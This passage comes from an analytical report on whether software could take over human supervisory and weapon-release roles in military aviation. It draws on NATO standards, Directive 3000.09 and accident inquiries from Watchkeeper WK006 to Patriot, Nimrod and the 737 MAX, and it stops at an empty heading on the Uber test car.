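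| Choosing a course of action the crew could not predict | Yes, under the general heading of judgement | Not under the first edition of the airworthiness standard |
| Deciding to release a weapon | Not in the 2009 list, but the draft Edition C requires skill with weapons in the Certified category | Not under the first edition of the airworthiness standard |

Neither standard tests whether software can take over the crew's judgement. NATO expects national authorities to deal with the excluded subjects through other forms of approval, so a country could test such software thoroughly by itself. But its allies would still have no agreed test to recognise, which common standards were meant to provide. NATO also has a standard for integrating weapons on unmanned aircraft, which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence dates to June 2017, but fitting a weapon safely is a different problem from deciding when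 to use it.

NATO has already filled one of the gaps, looking out for other traffic. Its current standard for "sense and avoid" systems, dated August 2025, sets minimum requirements for what they must do and how well. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NATO publishes new sense-and-avoid standard for UAS in unsegregated airspace*, it began as recommended practice and became a full standard after military and civil authorities, industry and technical experts validated it. NATO was still developing ways to demonstrate compliance, with Protector as the test aircraft.

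This is an encouraging precedent for converting a crew member's task into a machine test, though it took three editions. But collision avoidance is unusually easy to convert, because engineers can measure the distance between two aircraft and everyone agrees that they should not collide. Experts may disagree about whether an attack was justified even when they have all the facts.

### Rules on autonomous force

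Governments have separate rules for weapons that act without direct human control. The main American one is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, first before formal development and again before use in the field.

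The Pentagon also requires realistic testing of these weapons, including their software. That comes closer to filling the gap than either NATO standard does. However, the directive lets the meaning of "appropriate" vary with the weapon and the circumstances, so it does not specify how much judgement a qualified person must keep.

NATO adopted six principles for the military use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The responsibility and accountability principle calls for clear human responsibility, and governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The principles do not include pass marks, so an evaluator could not use them alone to decide whether a particular aircraft was reliable enough.

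Anderson (2025), in *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, wants to turn such principles into measurable limits. Anderson, an American fighter pilot at the same centre as Haider, points out that NATO's rules of engagement already contain some, including areas where no attack may take place, lists of sensitive targets, safe distances from friendly troops and estimates of civilian harm.

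A machine might obey a list of forbidden targets more reliably than a tired crew, and engineers could test this in thousands of simulated missions. Obeying the list would do less to establish that a target outside the forbidden areas was a proper one. Such limits therefore suit a machine that stops attacks better than one that authorises them.

### Who releases the weapon from an uncrewed wingman

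The question is most pressing for collaborative combat aircraft, the U.S. Air Force's term for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force planned to buy up to 1,000 of them and have the first ready for operations by 2030, according to Anderson.

Air Force officials gave an early account of who would authorise attacks by armed unmanned aircraft in DefenseScoop's *'Live, live, die'*, a news report that appears to date from late 2022. The aircraft would take off, land, keep formation and choose routes by themselves, but a person would have to consent before they released a weapon. Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel imagined an airman reviewing possible targets and telling the aircraft "live, live, die".

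Major General R. Scott Jobe said the person might make the choice with a button or a mark on a screen, and might also have to approve some electronic or cyber attacks. He could not see a way, in "the foreseeable future", to field a fully autonomous aircraft that was both effective and consistent with American values and the law of armed conflict. The plans may have changed since.

Jobe and Anderson both call the person who authorises an attack "on the loop". Other writers use that phrase for someone who watches and can intervene, and "in the loop" for someone whose approval is necessary. What the aircraft does when the person does nothing matters more than the label. The person authorises the attack only if the aircraft holds its fire until they approve. If it fires unless they stop it, a distracted or overloaded pilot will in effect have allowed the attack.

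It is also unclear who would be NATO's designated operator. The 2009 standard assumes that one person in a control station is responsible for the whole system. With an uncrewed wingman, a command centre might plan the mission, software might fly it and a pilot in another aircraft might approve the attack. The planners and the pilot could each give an inquiry an honest account of their own part, and the inquiry could still find that no one had been responsible for the whole system.

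### The case for delegating more

The military argument for giving these aircraft more autonomy begins with the pilot's workload. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that modern aircraft already give pilots more information than they can comfortably handle. If uncrewed aircraft cannot react to changes themselves, they will add to the workload of a pilot who is frightened and under physical strain.

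This problem gets worse as each pilot supervises more aircraft. CSIS imagines ten manned fighters flying with 100 uncrewed aircraft, or ten for each pilot. If each uncrewed aircraft needed a decision from its pilot once a minute, the pilot would have six seconds for each and no time left to fly. Training more people to share the work would be expensive and would give up part of the advantage of uncrewed aircraft.

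Lost links are another difficulty. In another CSIS scenario, a commander learns that enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away, and sends the uncrewed aircraft to protect it while the manned fighters continue their mission. The pilots who had been supervising the uncrewed aircraft are then far behind, so somebody else must approve any attack over a long radio link, which the enemy has strong reason to jam. If the uncrewed aircraft can fire only with permission, they cannot fire while the link is jammed.

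Anderson concludes that NATO must prepare for warfare with the human "out of the loop". He cites rapid development in many countries and a flight in May 2024, when AI software flew a modified F-16, with the Secretary of the U.S. Air Force on board, in mock dogfights against a piloted fighter. The flight is good evidence that software can manoeuvre a fighter but poor evidence that it can choose targets, because the opponent's identity in a mock dogfight is known from the start.

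### The reply

The workload argument is strongest for tasks other than releasing weapons. Flying in formation, choosing a route and sorting sensor data take up much of a pilot's attention, and the Air Force already planned to automate some of this work. Automating it could give the pilot more time to consider each attack. The argument for delegating the attack itself is convincing only if the remaining decisions still arrive faster than a person can make them.

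When several missiles approach at once, a person may not have time to approve each shot. But firing automatically at that speed also leaves nobody time to notice a mistake, a danger that became clear when Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Automatic fire is easier to justify against an incoming missile, which carries no people, than against a vehicle on a road. An air force could therefore allow it against some kinds of target and require a person's consent for the rest.

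An aircraft that loses its link can also hold fire and return to base. NATO's airworthiness standard provides for automatic recovery to a safe, unpopulated place after a serious failure. Returning does little harm on a reconnaissance flight, but people could die if the aircraft was protecting a crew under attack. A commander might reduce that risk by approving particular targets before the link failed, much as a controller in a Type 3 control clears several attacks in advance. The approval would need to expire when circumstances changed, and the aircraft would have to detect the change without help.

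The numbers argument is harder to answer because it also counts against keeping a person in charge only as a formality. A pilot with six seconds to judge each target would probably accept most of the software's recommendations. For the pilot's consent to be meaningful, an air force would have to limit how many aircraft each pilot supervised and test in exercises how often pilots rejected bad recommendations while supervising that many.

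## Inquiries into supervisors who were unqualified or absent

Qualification rules are based on the assumption that dangerous work is safer when a qualified person supervises it. Accident investigations can provide evidence for or against this, because investigators can check whether the supervisor held the right qualification, was present and did the job properly. The fullest example in this section is the loss of a British Army drone in fog on 2 November 2015. The drone's supervisors had several of the shortcomings that qualification rules are meant to prevent, but its landing software was also seriously flawed.

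### Three attempts to land in fog

Watchkeeper is an unarmed surveillance drone with a wingspan of almost 11 metres. The crew give it instructions from a ground control station but cannot move its control surfaces directly. An onboard computer flies and lands the aircraft. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) reconstructs the last flight of WK006, a Watchkeeper that took off from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire shortly after 11 a.m.

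It was a training flight. The pilot and the payload operator, who works the cameras and radar, had finished their course in mid-October and had not flown since. The Army wanted to train them quickly as captains and instructors because a new pilots' course was due to start in January. The captain, who sat behind them, was a Watchkeeper instructor with 92 hours' live flying on the aircraft.

Visibility at take-off was 150 metres. The early forecast was for better weather in the afternoon, but forecasters were becoming less hopeful around take-off. The captain saw the fog as an opportunity to show the trainees how the radar worked through cloud. He and the officer who authorised the flight also thought that flying in poor weather would give the trainees confidence in the system. The documents issued to crews set no limits on cloud or visibility for landing, and one of them described Watchkeeper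 as an all-weather aircraft.

By the time the crew brought the aircraft back to land, the cloud was below 100 feet and visibility was 200 metres. The ground radar that normally guides the landing was not working, so the aircraft relied on satellite navigation, an accepted alternative. It began its first approach at 15:38 and aborted almost immediately, then aborted a second in the same way at 15:42. Less than three minutes later, after discussing the problem with the authorising officer, the crew selected "Master Override".

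### What Master Override did

Master Override makes the aircraft continue its landing whatever faults the computer detects, although the crew can still abort manually. It is recommended for situations in which another circuit would put people at greater risk, as might happen when fuel is running out. WK006 had taken off with enough fuel for about 14 hours and had been flying for less than five.

The aircraft has two laser altimeters, which measure its height just before touchdown. When they show less than a metre, the computer starts checking whether the wheels have touched the ground. It infers this from the aircraft's acceleration and how fast the nose is tipping, not from a switch on the wheels. If the aircraft is not rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds, the computer aborts the landing.

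On all three approaches, cloud beneath the aircraft reflected the lasers, and the altimeters showed less than a metre when the aircraft was hundreds of feet up, so the computer began checking for a touchdown far too early. On the first approach, it detected none and aborted when the time ran out. On the second, it registered a touchdown and then a bounce, but again aborted when the time ran out.

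On the third approach, the aircraft pitched down to join its glide path, and the computer again registered a touchdown and a bounce. This time Master Override suppressed the abort. With the aircraft at 325 feet, 58 seconds before impact, the computer recorded it as on the ground. The computer rejected both laser altimeters as unreliable 22 seconds before impact, but kept the false ground status that had depended on their readings.

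The descent was normal until the aircraft was 23 feet above the runway. The computer then began the next stage of its landing sequence, which pushes the nose down to press the front wheel onto the runway. The aircraft dived and hit the ground about a second and a half later, more than 100 metres short of its planned touchdown point. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was beyond economical repair.

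The automatic abort had protected the aircraft twice before people switched it off, which supports letting a machine stop a dangerous action. But the same computer then flew the aircraft into the ground. Both the override and the flawed software were necessary for the crash to happen.

### Who could have stopped the landing

The panel judged that the crew had selected Master Override too early. They had enough fuel to hold, ask for advice or wait for better weather. Waiting might not have been enough. An hour after the crash, the airfield recorded only a slight improvement, and an aircraft starting its approach could still have had cloud beneath it. A call to Thales, the lead contractor, might have helped more. Since 2013 Thales had restricted landings in this kind of cloud at its own test airfield, without telling the Army.

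The authorising officer was in the control station and had the best chance to suggest that call. He was a civilian contractor with 435 hours of live flying on Watchkeeper, more than twice as many as the three crew members combined. But he had taken only a general course for authorising officers. He had missed the Royal Artillery's briefing day, and the panel found no evidence of further training for the role. He wore no headset, so he could not fully discuss the problem with the crew or assess their plan.

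His case illustrates why performing a task and supervising it are separate skills. He probably knew more about flying Watchkeeper than anyone else in the room, but nobody had trained him to question another crew's decision under pressure.

The flying supervisor was responsible for the overall safety of the unit's flying. The brigade required anyone in this post to be qualified on a type of aircraft they supervised, or to become qualified within six months. He was not qualified on Watchkeeper, and there were no plans for him to qualify in that time. He was fairly new to the post, so the six months may not have run out. Without the qualification he could not authorise flights himself, and he relied on the captain and the authorising officer to decide whether to launch.

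After the morning briefings, the flying supervisor took no active part in the flight. He first heard of the landing problems when the aircraft crashed, nearly 13 minutes after the first failed approach. It is hard to know what he would have done with an earlier warning, and someone unfamiliar with Watchkeeper might have deferred to the two experienced people in the control station. But he could have asked how much fuel was left and whether anyone had called Thales without understanding the landing software. Crews of the RAF's Reaper drones routinely consult their superiors and the manufacturer before acting on a problem.

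The Army listed a Watchkeeper qualification as "desirable" for 11 supervisory, safety and staff posts further up the chain of command, but nobody in those posts held one either. They broke no rule, and many had considerable experience of Watchkeeper's predecessor, the Hermes 450. But the two aircraft differ most in how they take off and land, and that was the knowledge that mattered on 2 November.

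### What the panel counted as a cause

The panel sorted its findings by how closely they related to the crash. Anyone using WK006 as evidence for qualification rules needs to distinguish between these categories.

| Category | Meaning | Main findings about people and supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Causal factor | Led directly to the accident | None, since all three concerned the cloud or the landing software |
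| Contributory factor | Made the accident more likely | The authorising officer's lack of training for the role, the selection of Master Override, and the decision-making behind it |
| Other factor | Did not affect this accident but could affect a future one | The captain and the authorising officer did not meet all the currency requirements |
| Observation | Not relevant to the accident but worth correcting | The flying supervisor was not qualified on Watchkeeper, flying supervision was inadequate, and too few people in the chain of command had the right qualifications |

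The panel recorded the flying supervisor's missing qualification as an observation and did not blame the crash on it. Its strongest finding about supervision concerned the authorising officer, who was qualified to fly the aircraft but poorly prepared to authorise its flights.

The categories are not clearly separate. The Authority's director general endorsed the panel's findings but wrote that "weak supervision" had influenced the decision to use Master Override, along with the crew's limited understanding of the system and their experience of an earlier crash. He may have meant only supervision by the authorising officer. But inadequate supervision of the whole unit also seems likely to have affected what its members did in an emergency.

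A contributory factor is not necessarily a mistake. The panel listed the decision to fly with low cloud forecast for the landing as a contributory factor, but considered the decision reasonable because no rule forbade it and the trainees needed the practice.

The panel recommended that flying supervisors qualify on Watchkeeper and be in current practice before starting the job, that authorising officers have their own training, and that engineers change the software so that it could not carry out landing actions in mid-air. More Watchkeepers crashed in later years. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that ice in an airspeed sensor led to one loss and that a computer failure was the likely cause of another. Better supervision on the ground might not have prevented either.

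### Qualified but not proficient

In September 2023 the U.S. Air Force lost an MQ-9 drone worth $26.1 million, although its supervisor was present and highly qualified. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* summarises the investigation. A crew in Ohio was flying the aircraft back to Africa when one of its two sources of electrical power failed. The remaining source could run the flight controls all the way home, but the satellite link to the crew would last only until the batteries ran down. The crew needed to program an emergency route so that the aircraft could return without them.

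The inexperienced pilot identified the fault correctly but then made numerous errors in the checklist. While the pilot was still working through it, the operations supervisor suggested resetting the generator, which crews should attempt only if they cannot otherwise save the aircraft. This made the crew unsure what had failed. The pilot also calculated the remaining flying time as if both power sources had failed.

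The crew decided to crash-land at a nearby base. The supervisor then told the pilot to climb and lower the landing gear, which slowed the aircraft and made the base harder to reach. They decided instead to bring the aircraft down in the sea near an American ship, and left it circling there. The batteries ran out before anyone programmed the route home, and the aircraft circled for more than two hours until it had no fuel left.

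The investigators found that the crew could have saved the aircraft at any time before the batteries ran out. They described the supervisor, who was the only person speaking to the launch crew and the air operations centres, as "the source of confusion". The supervisor was an evaluator pilot, trusted to examine other pilots, but had also failed to follow the checklist. This person would have met a qualification requirement, yet there might have been less damage if the supervisor had been absent.

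The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the pilot of a Predator B drone that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 was not proficient in emergency procedures. U.S. Customs and Border Protection was using the drone for surveillance. According to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Range Of Safety Issues In UAV Investigation*, the pilot's console locked up, and while dealing with the problem the pilot accidentally shut off the fuel to the engine. The drone came down in a thinly populated residential area and injured no one.

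In its first investigation of an unmanned aircraft accident, the Board made 22 safety recommendations. Consoles had locked up before, and nobody had solved the problem. The Board's chairman, Mark Rosenker, said that no one would tolerate this in the cockpit of a manned aircraft. As at Boscombe Down, a person without the right training had to compensate for defective equipment.

### Two deaths on British ranges

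Private Conor McPherson died during night-time live firing at Otterburn in northern England on 22 August 2016. The Defence Safety Authority's *Death of a Soldier Participating in Live Fire Tactical Training* (2017) describes the British Army's layers of supervision for this kind of training. A senior planning officer appoints and mentors a range conducting officer, who is responsible for carrying out the firing safely. The range conducting officer directs safety supervisors, who watch the soldiers. Planning live firing requires a qualification, and safety supervisors need at least a more limited one. The death alone is not evidence that anybody in this chain was unqualified or absent.

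*Determination into the death of Joe William Spencer* (Aitken, 2025) gives the findings of a public inquiry, including a specific finding about an absent supervisor. The inquiry was led by Aitken, a sheriff (a Scottish judge). Lance Corporal Spencer, 24, was training as a sniper when he died on 1 November 2016 at a range near Tain in the Scottish Highlands. He was holding his rifle upright close to his body when it went off unintentionally.

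After the first shooting session that afternoon, the students should have unloaded their rifles using a set drill, but an instructor gave the wrong words of command. A safety supervisor had left the firing line and did not watch Spencer unload. Nobody ordered all the students to carry out the normal safety procedures when they left the firing point between the day and night sessions.

Aitken found that Spencer might have lived if the instructor had given the correct commands and Spencer had followed them. He also found that Spencer might have lived if the safety supervisor had not only stayed but also watched Spencer's drill and noticed anything wrong with it.

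Aitken also found that the students should have completed all their lessons on the rifle before taking the handling test. The Army recorded the tests but not the lessons, so it was unclear whether Spencer had attended every lesson. Aitken still found no defect in the system of working that had contributed to the death, and he made no recommendations. In his view, then, the precautions that might have saved Spencer depended on what people did that day.

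### An approval without the qualification

In New Zealand, an army lieutenant colonel approved a live-firing exercise without holding the qualification required for part of the approval. The NZ Herald reported that nobody was hurt. Everyone who planned the exercise and supervised safety on the range was qualified, and the lieutenant colonel did not directly supervise it. A senior colonel later reviewed the safety plan and concluded that no one had been at risk.

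The army's quality-assurance checks had missed the problem. An unnamed source told the newspaper that audits probably covered only about one in ten qualifications. The officer's superiors counselled him and expected him to face disciplinary action.

Nothing went wrong on the range in this case, which suggests that other qualified people can make up for one unqualified signatory. The army still held the officer accountable for breaking the rule, and it could not have disciplined software for the same error.

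### The flights nobody investigated

None of these cases can show how much a qualification reduces accidents. The Army had been flying Watchkeeper at Boscombe Down since March 2015, with one short break. Many of the supervisory weaknesses existed before the flying supervisor was appointed, so earlier flights that landed safely probably had some of them too. If nine flights in ten had no type-qualified supervisor and the qualification made no difference, then on average nine crashes in ten would also have no type-qualified supervisor.

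An inquiry normally examines one accident. Investigators can establish that a supervisor was untrained and explain how this might have mattered, but they cannot measure from one accident how much qualified supervision affects the accident rate. To measure that, researchers would need accident rates for similar flights with and without qualified supervisors, in similar weather and with similar crews.

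Successful supervision is also hard to see. If the authorising officer had put on a headset and persuaded the crew to call Thales, WK006 might have landed safely on a later attempt, and the conversation would have been forgotten within a week. Inquiries are therefore likely to make human supervisors look worse than they are, and comparing these failures with a machine's average performance in tests would be unfair to the supervisors.

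Investigators also judge decisions knowing the outcome. The crew's use of Master Override looks premature partly because the aircraft crashed, and the same decision might have drawn no comment if the cloud had cleared. Armed forces could reduce both problems by recording when supervisors step in, including unnecessarily, and what happens next.

### What a machine could have caught

With those limits in mind, some of the failures look easy for a machine to prevent, and poor record-keeping is the simplest. The Watchkeeper unit's records were so poor that neither the authorising officer nor the flying supervisor could readily have checked whether the crew were current. The panel recommended a proper tracking system. Software can apply currency rules as detailed as those for joint terminal attack controllers. It could also reject signatures from unqualified officers like those in New Zealand,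 where auditors found a small sample of such cases later.

Such a system would depend on what people entered. It could not have shown whether Spencer had attended his lessons, because the Army did not record attendance. It would also stop a competent person from working if a clerk forgot to update that person's file, so somebody would need the authority to correct mistakes quickly.

A machine could also have monitored the unloading drill at Tain. Cameras could have covered every firing position, and speech recognition could have compared the instructor's commands with the approved wording. Unlike the safety supervisor, the system would not have left the firing line. Engineers would still have to show that it could detect an incomplete drill from the available camera angles and in failing light. Someone would also have to stop the soldier from walking away when the alarm sounded.

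Constant attention would also have helped the drone crews. An automatic message could have alerted the Watchkeeper flying supervisor to the first failed approach at 15:38. The MQ-9's software could have warned that the batteries were running down and that the crew had not programmed a route home. Neither alert needs advanced AI, and both would give the existing supervisor better information without taking a function away from a qualified person.

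A stricter measure, blocking Master Override while the aircraft had plenty of fuel, would have prevented the crash at 15:50. However, the aircraft had to land eventually, and if the cloud had stayed until the fuel was low, the crew might have had to use the override then, with the same result.

### Unfamiliar faults and bad plans

The landing fault itself would have been much harder for an automated supervisor to handle, because one that used the same laser altimeters would have received the same false heights. Other onboard instruments showed the aircraft's true height, so a designer could have added a cross-check, but only after realising that the computer might record a landing at 325 feet.

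The Army had some warning, because a year earlier another Watchkeeper had crashed after its computer falsely registered a landing. A gust of wind had triggered that error, whereas WK006's occurred as the aircraft pitched down to join its glide path. Measures aimed at the earlier conditions did not prevent the second crash. Even after months of work, the panel did not understand the software well enough to say whether other conditions could produce the same fault. A machine supervisor working from a list of known faults could likewise have missed one triggered by new conditions.

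Human supervisors did no better at finding the fault. But a good supervisor could have recognised that nobody understood why the aircraft kept aborting, and refused to remove its protection until somebody did. The AI systems of 2026 are far more capable than Watchkeeper's computer, and one might well advise the same. These inquiries cannot show how reliably it would do so, or whether a crew would listen.

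Challenging the original plan would have been harder still. The panel found that the people involved had complied with the weather rules available to them, so software that checked compliance would have approved the flight. The problem was that the rules set no weather limits for landing. Someone needed to ask whether two newly trained operators should practise in fog with an aircraft that the Army did not fully understand. The answer might still have been yes, because the Army needed instructors by January. Weighing that need against the risk was a decision for people with authority over the training programme.

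Machines have an advantage when investigators want to know exactly what happened. Watchkeeper's computer recorded its errors to a fraction of a second, whereas the crew and the authorising officer remembered the weather forecast differently. But to interpret the computer's record, the panel needed a description of the landing software that belonged to one of the manufacturers. The panel could read the full document only under the supervision of Thales and the company that built the aircraft. An armed force that let software supervise would need to secure a right to that information before an accident happened.

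It would also need to decide how often the software should give advice. The MQ-9's supervisor was attentive and gave plenty of advice, much of it while the pilot was still working through a checklist. Software doesn't tire, so it could interrupt even more. Any trial of an automated supervisor should therefore include emergencies in which the right response is to let the pilot finish the checklist.

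## Inquiries into automation that was approved or trusted wrongly

Before a machine takes over part of a supervisor's work, somebody has to decide that it is fit for the job. Inquiries into a missile battery, an airliner and a test car show how that decision can go wrong. In all three cases, people were expected to catch the machine's mistakes and failed to. Another inquiry examined the Nimrod, an old RAF patrol aircraft that flew under its crew's control. It is relevant because the Nimrod had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe enough to fly, and regulators would probably want one before they let a machine supervise anything.

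### The Patriot batteries

Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines a radar, a computer and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, reports that the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world, and that an ordinary descent met them.

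A friendly aircraft should identify itself by answering a coded radio signal. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not try the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

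The U.S. Army had approved Patriot long before, for somewhat different conditions. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system on and off since the late 1970s, describes the history in *Patriot Wars*. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot needed a high level of automation to engage Iraqi missiles, and the Army came to rely on the mode. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect.

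*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, cites evidence that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training.

The crew had about a minute to catch the error. They were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley criticizes the Army for concentrating on certifying crews for the duty roster and testing them on drills. These crews were formally qualified supervisors, but the qualification did not measure whether they could tell when the machine was wrong.

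After the Tornado's loss, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that a person could check each target before firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire. The order caused a launcher to fire, and the interceptor hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

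The British board listed eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss, including the classification criteria, the rules for firing in self-defence, the crew's training and the aircraft's faulty identification equipment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the U.S. military's news service DVIDS, reported that the American investigators found no negligence. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order. Hawley considered that unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

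A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The task force concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, was suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

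Patriot hit two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But it had only nine real missiles to shoot at, so those two mistakes were two of its eleven engagements. An authority that looked only at the error rate per aircraft would have approved the system, but it might not have if it had also asked how often a "missile" on the screen would really be a missile.

The task force wanted operators to have more control. *Machine Failing* doubts that this would have been enough, because even experienced operators would have had very little time or information to overrule the computer. The task force also recommended repairing the identification system and giving returning aircraft safe corridors, neither of which depends on anyone's reactions. Training exercises had shown many times before the war that the identification system performed poorly, and the task force was "puzzled" that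 nobody had fixed it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto hot pipes. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in the speech *Zen and Safety Cases* that the fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The engineers who assessed the aircraft on the ground were responsible for catching the hazard, and the crew were not expected to catch it and had no means of doing so.

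The Ministry of Defence commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod in 2001, decades after the aircraft entered service. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

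Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Both groups included the hazard of fire around the hot pipes. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the work was complete and ready for signature. QinetiQ endorsed the safety case without properly checking it.

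A careful reader of the hazard list could have asked why so many hazards were unresolved. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was already safe, which turned the safety case into a paper exercise. Nimrods had flown for more than thirty years, which gave some support to the assumption, but a rare fault can stay hidden for a long time. There had also been a warning of this one in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, while the safety case was still unfinished. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's view that the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

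Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the deaths. He named and criticised ten people from across the three organisations. He also found that the ministry had let responsibility for airworthiness become diluted, leaving it as a part-time duty for people who were also under pressure to save money. In *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he recalled that many of his 84 recommendations were about making clear who was responsible for what.

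This led to the role of duty holder, a named officer who is personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying under their command and can stop it if the risk is too high. The British forces appoint duty holders at three levels, from the commander of a station or force up to the head of the service. A duty holder refers any risk too serious for them to accept to the next level up. This makes it harder for a manufacturer, a project team and an adviser each to assume that someone else has read the file.

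The government accepted 80 of the recommendations, including one to create an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which began work on 1 April 2010. The Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) lists the four that the government rejected. One would have renamed safety cases "risk cases", presumably so that their writers would look for danger rather than try to prove safety. Another would have created a professional body for safety experts.

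Naming a duty holder does not guarantee safety, since the system was in force when Watchkeeper WK006 crashed in 2015 with an unqualified flying supervisor. The system is still a model for an armed force that wants to use an automated supervisor, because a named officer would have to accept the risk before the machine started work. The officer would also need a safety case that someone independent had read.

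### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had new engines that differed in size and position from those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tailplane to push the nose down in some conditions. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier models.

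MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air. If the sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS could reset and push it down again. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among its safety issues. A Lion Air flight crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that the crashes killed 346 people.

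The FAA had approved the aircraft in March 2017 but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Under this arrangement, some Boeing engineers act for the FAA and decide whether their employer's design meets the rules. The FAA later asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine the approval, and they reported in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

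Most aviation authorities use delegation, and the reviewers wrote that even a large amount of it need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Its Boeing oversight office was understaffed, and some of its engineers had limited experience of important parts of the aircraft. There were also signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA.

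Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it during development to low speeds, where it became much more aggressive. Boeing did not consistently update the safety assessments to match. FAA rules also let a manufacturer treat a new version of an old aircraft as a set of changes, and some of the rules that applied to the 737 MAX dated from the original 737's approval in 1967. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for changed aircraft, but that the procedure was good at checking separate changes and poor at checking how they worked together.

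Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would correct an MCAS failure by acting immediately to relieve the heavy forces they felt on the controls. The pilots on both flights did not respond as assumed. They faced several alarms at once, and the Lion Air pilots had probably never heard of MCAS because its description had been removed from the draft crew manual. Without that description, the FAA's training specialists also could not judge what pilots needed to learn.

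The House of Representatives' transportation committee published its own report in September 2020. It found that federal guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and had called the result "catastrophic". The committee also found that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but its findings on oversight largely match those of the nonpartisan technical reviewers.

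About a week after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for stopping unwanted tailplane movement to the flight manual. It let the aircraft keep flying, so for the four months until the second crash it was still depending on pilots to make up for a fault in the design.

Product approval and pilot licensing are each meant to protect against failures in the other. The designers of the 737 MAX relied on pilots to handle a failure, and the pilots trusted that the regulator had not approved a design that required more than they could do.

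### The Uber test car in Tempe

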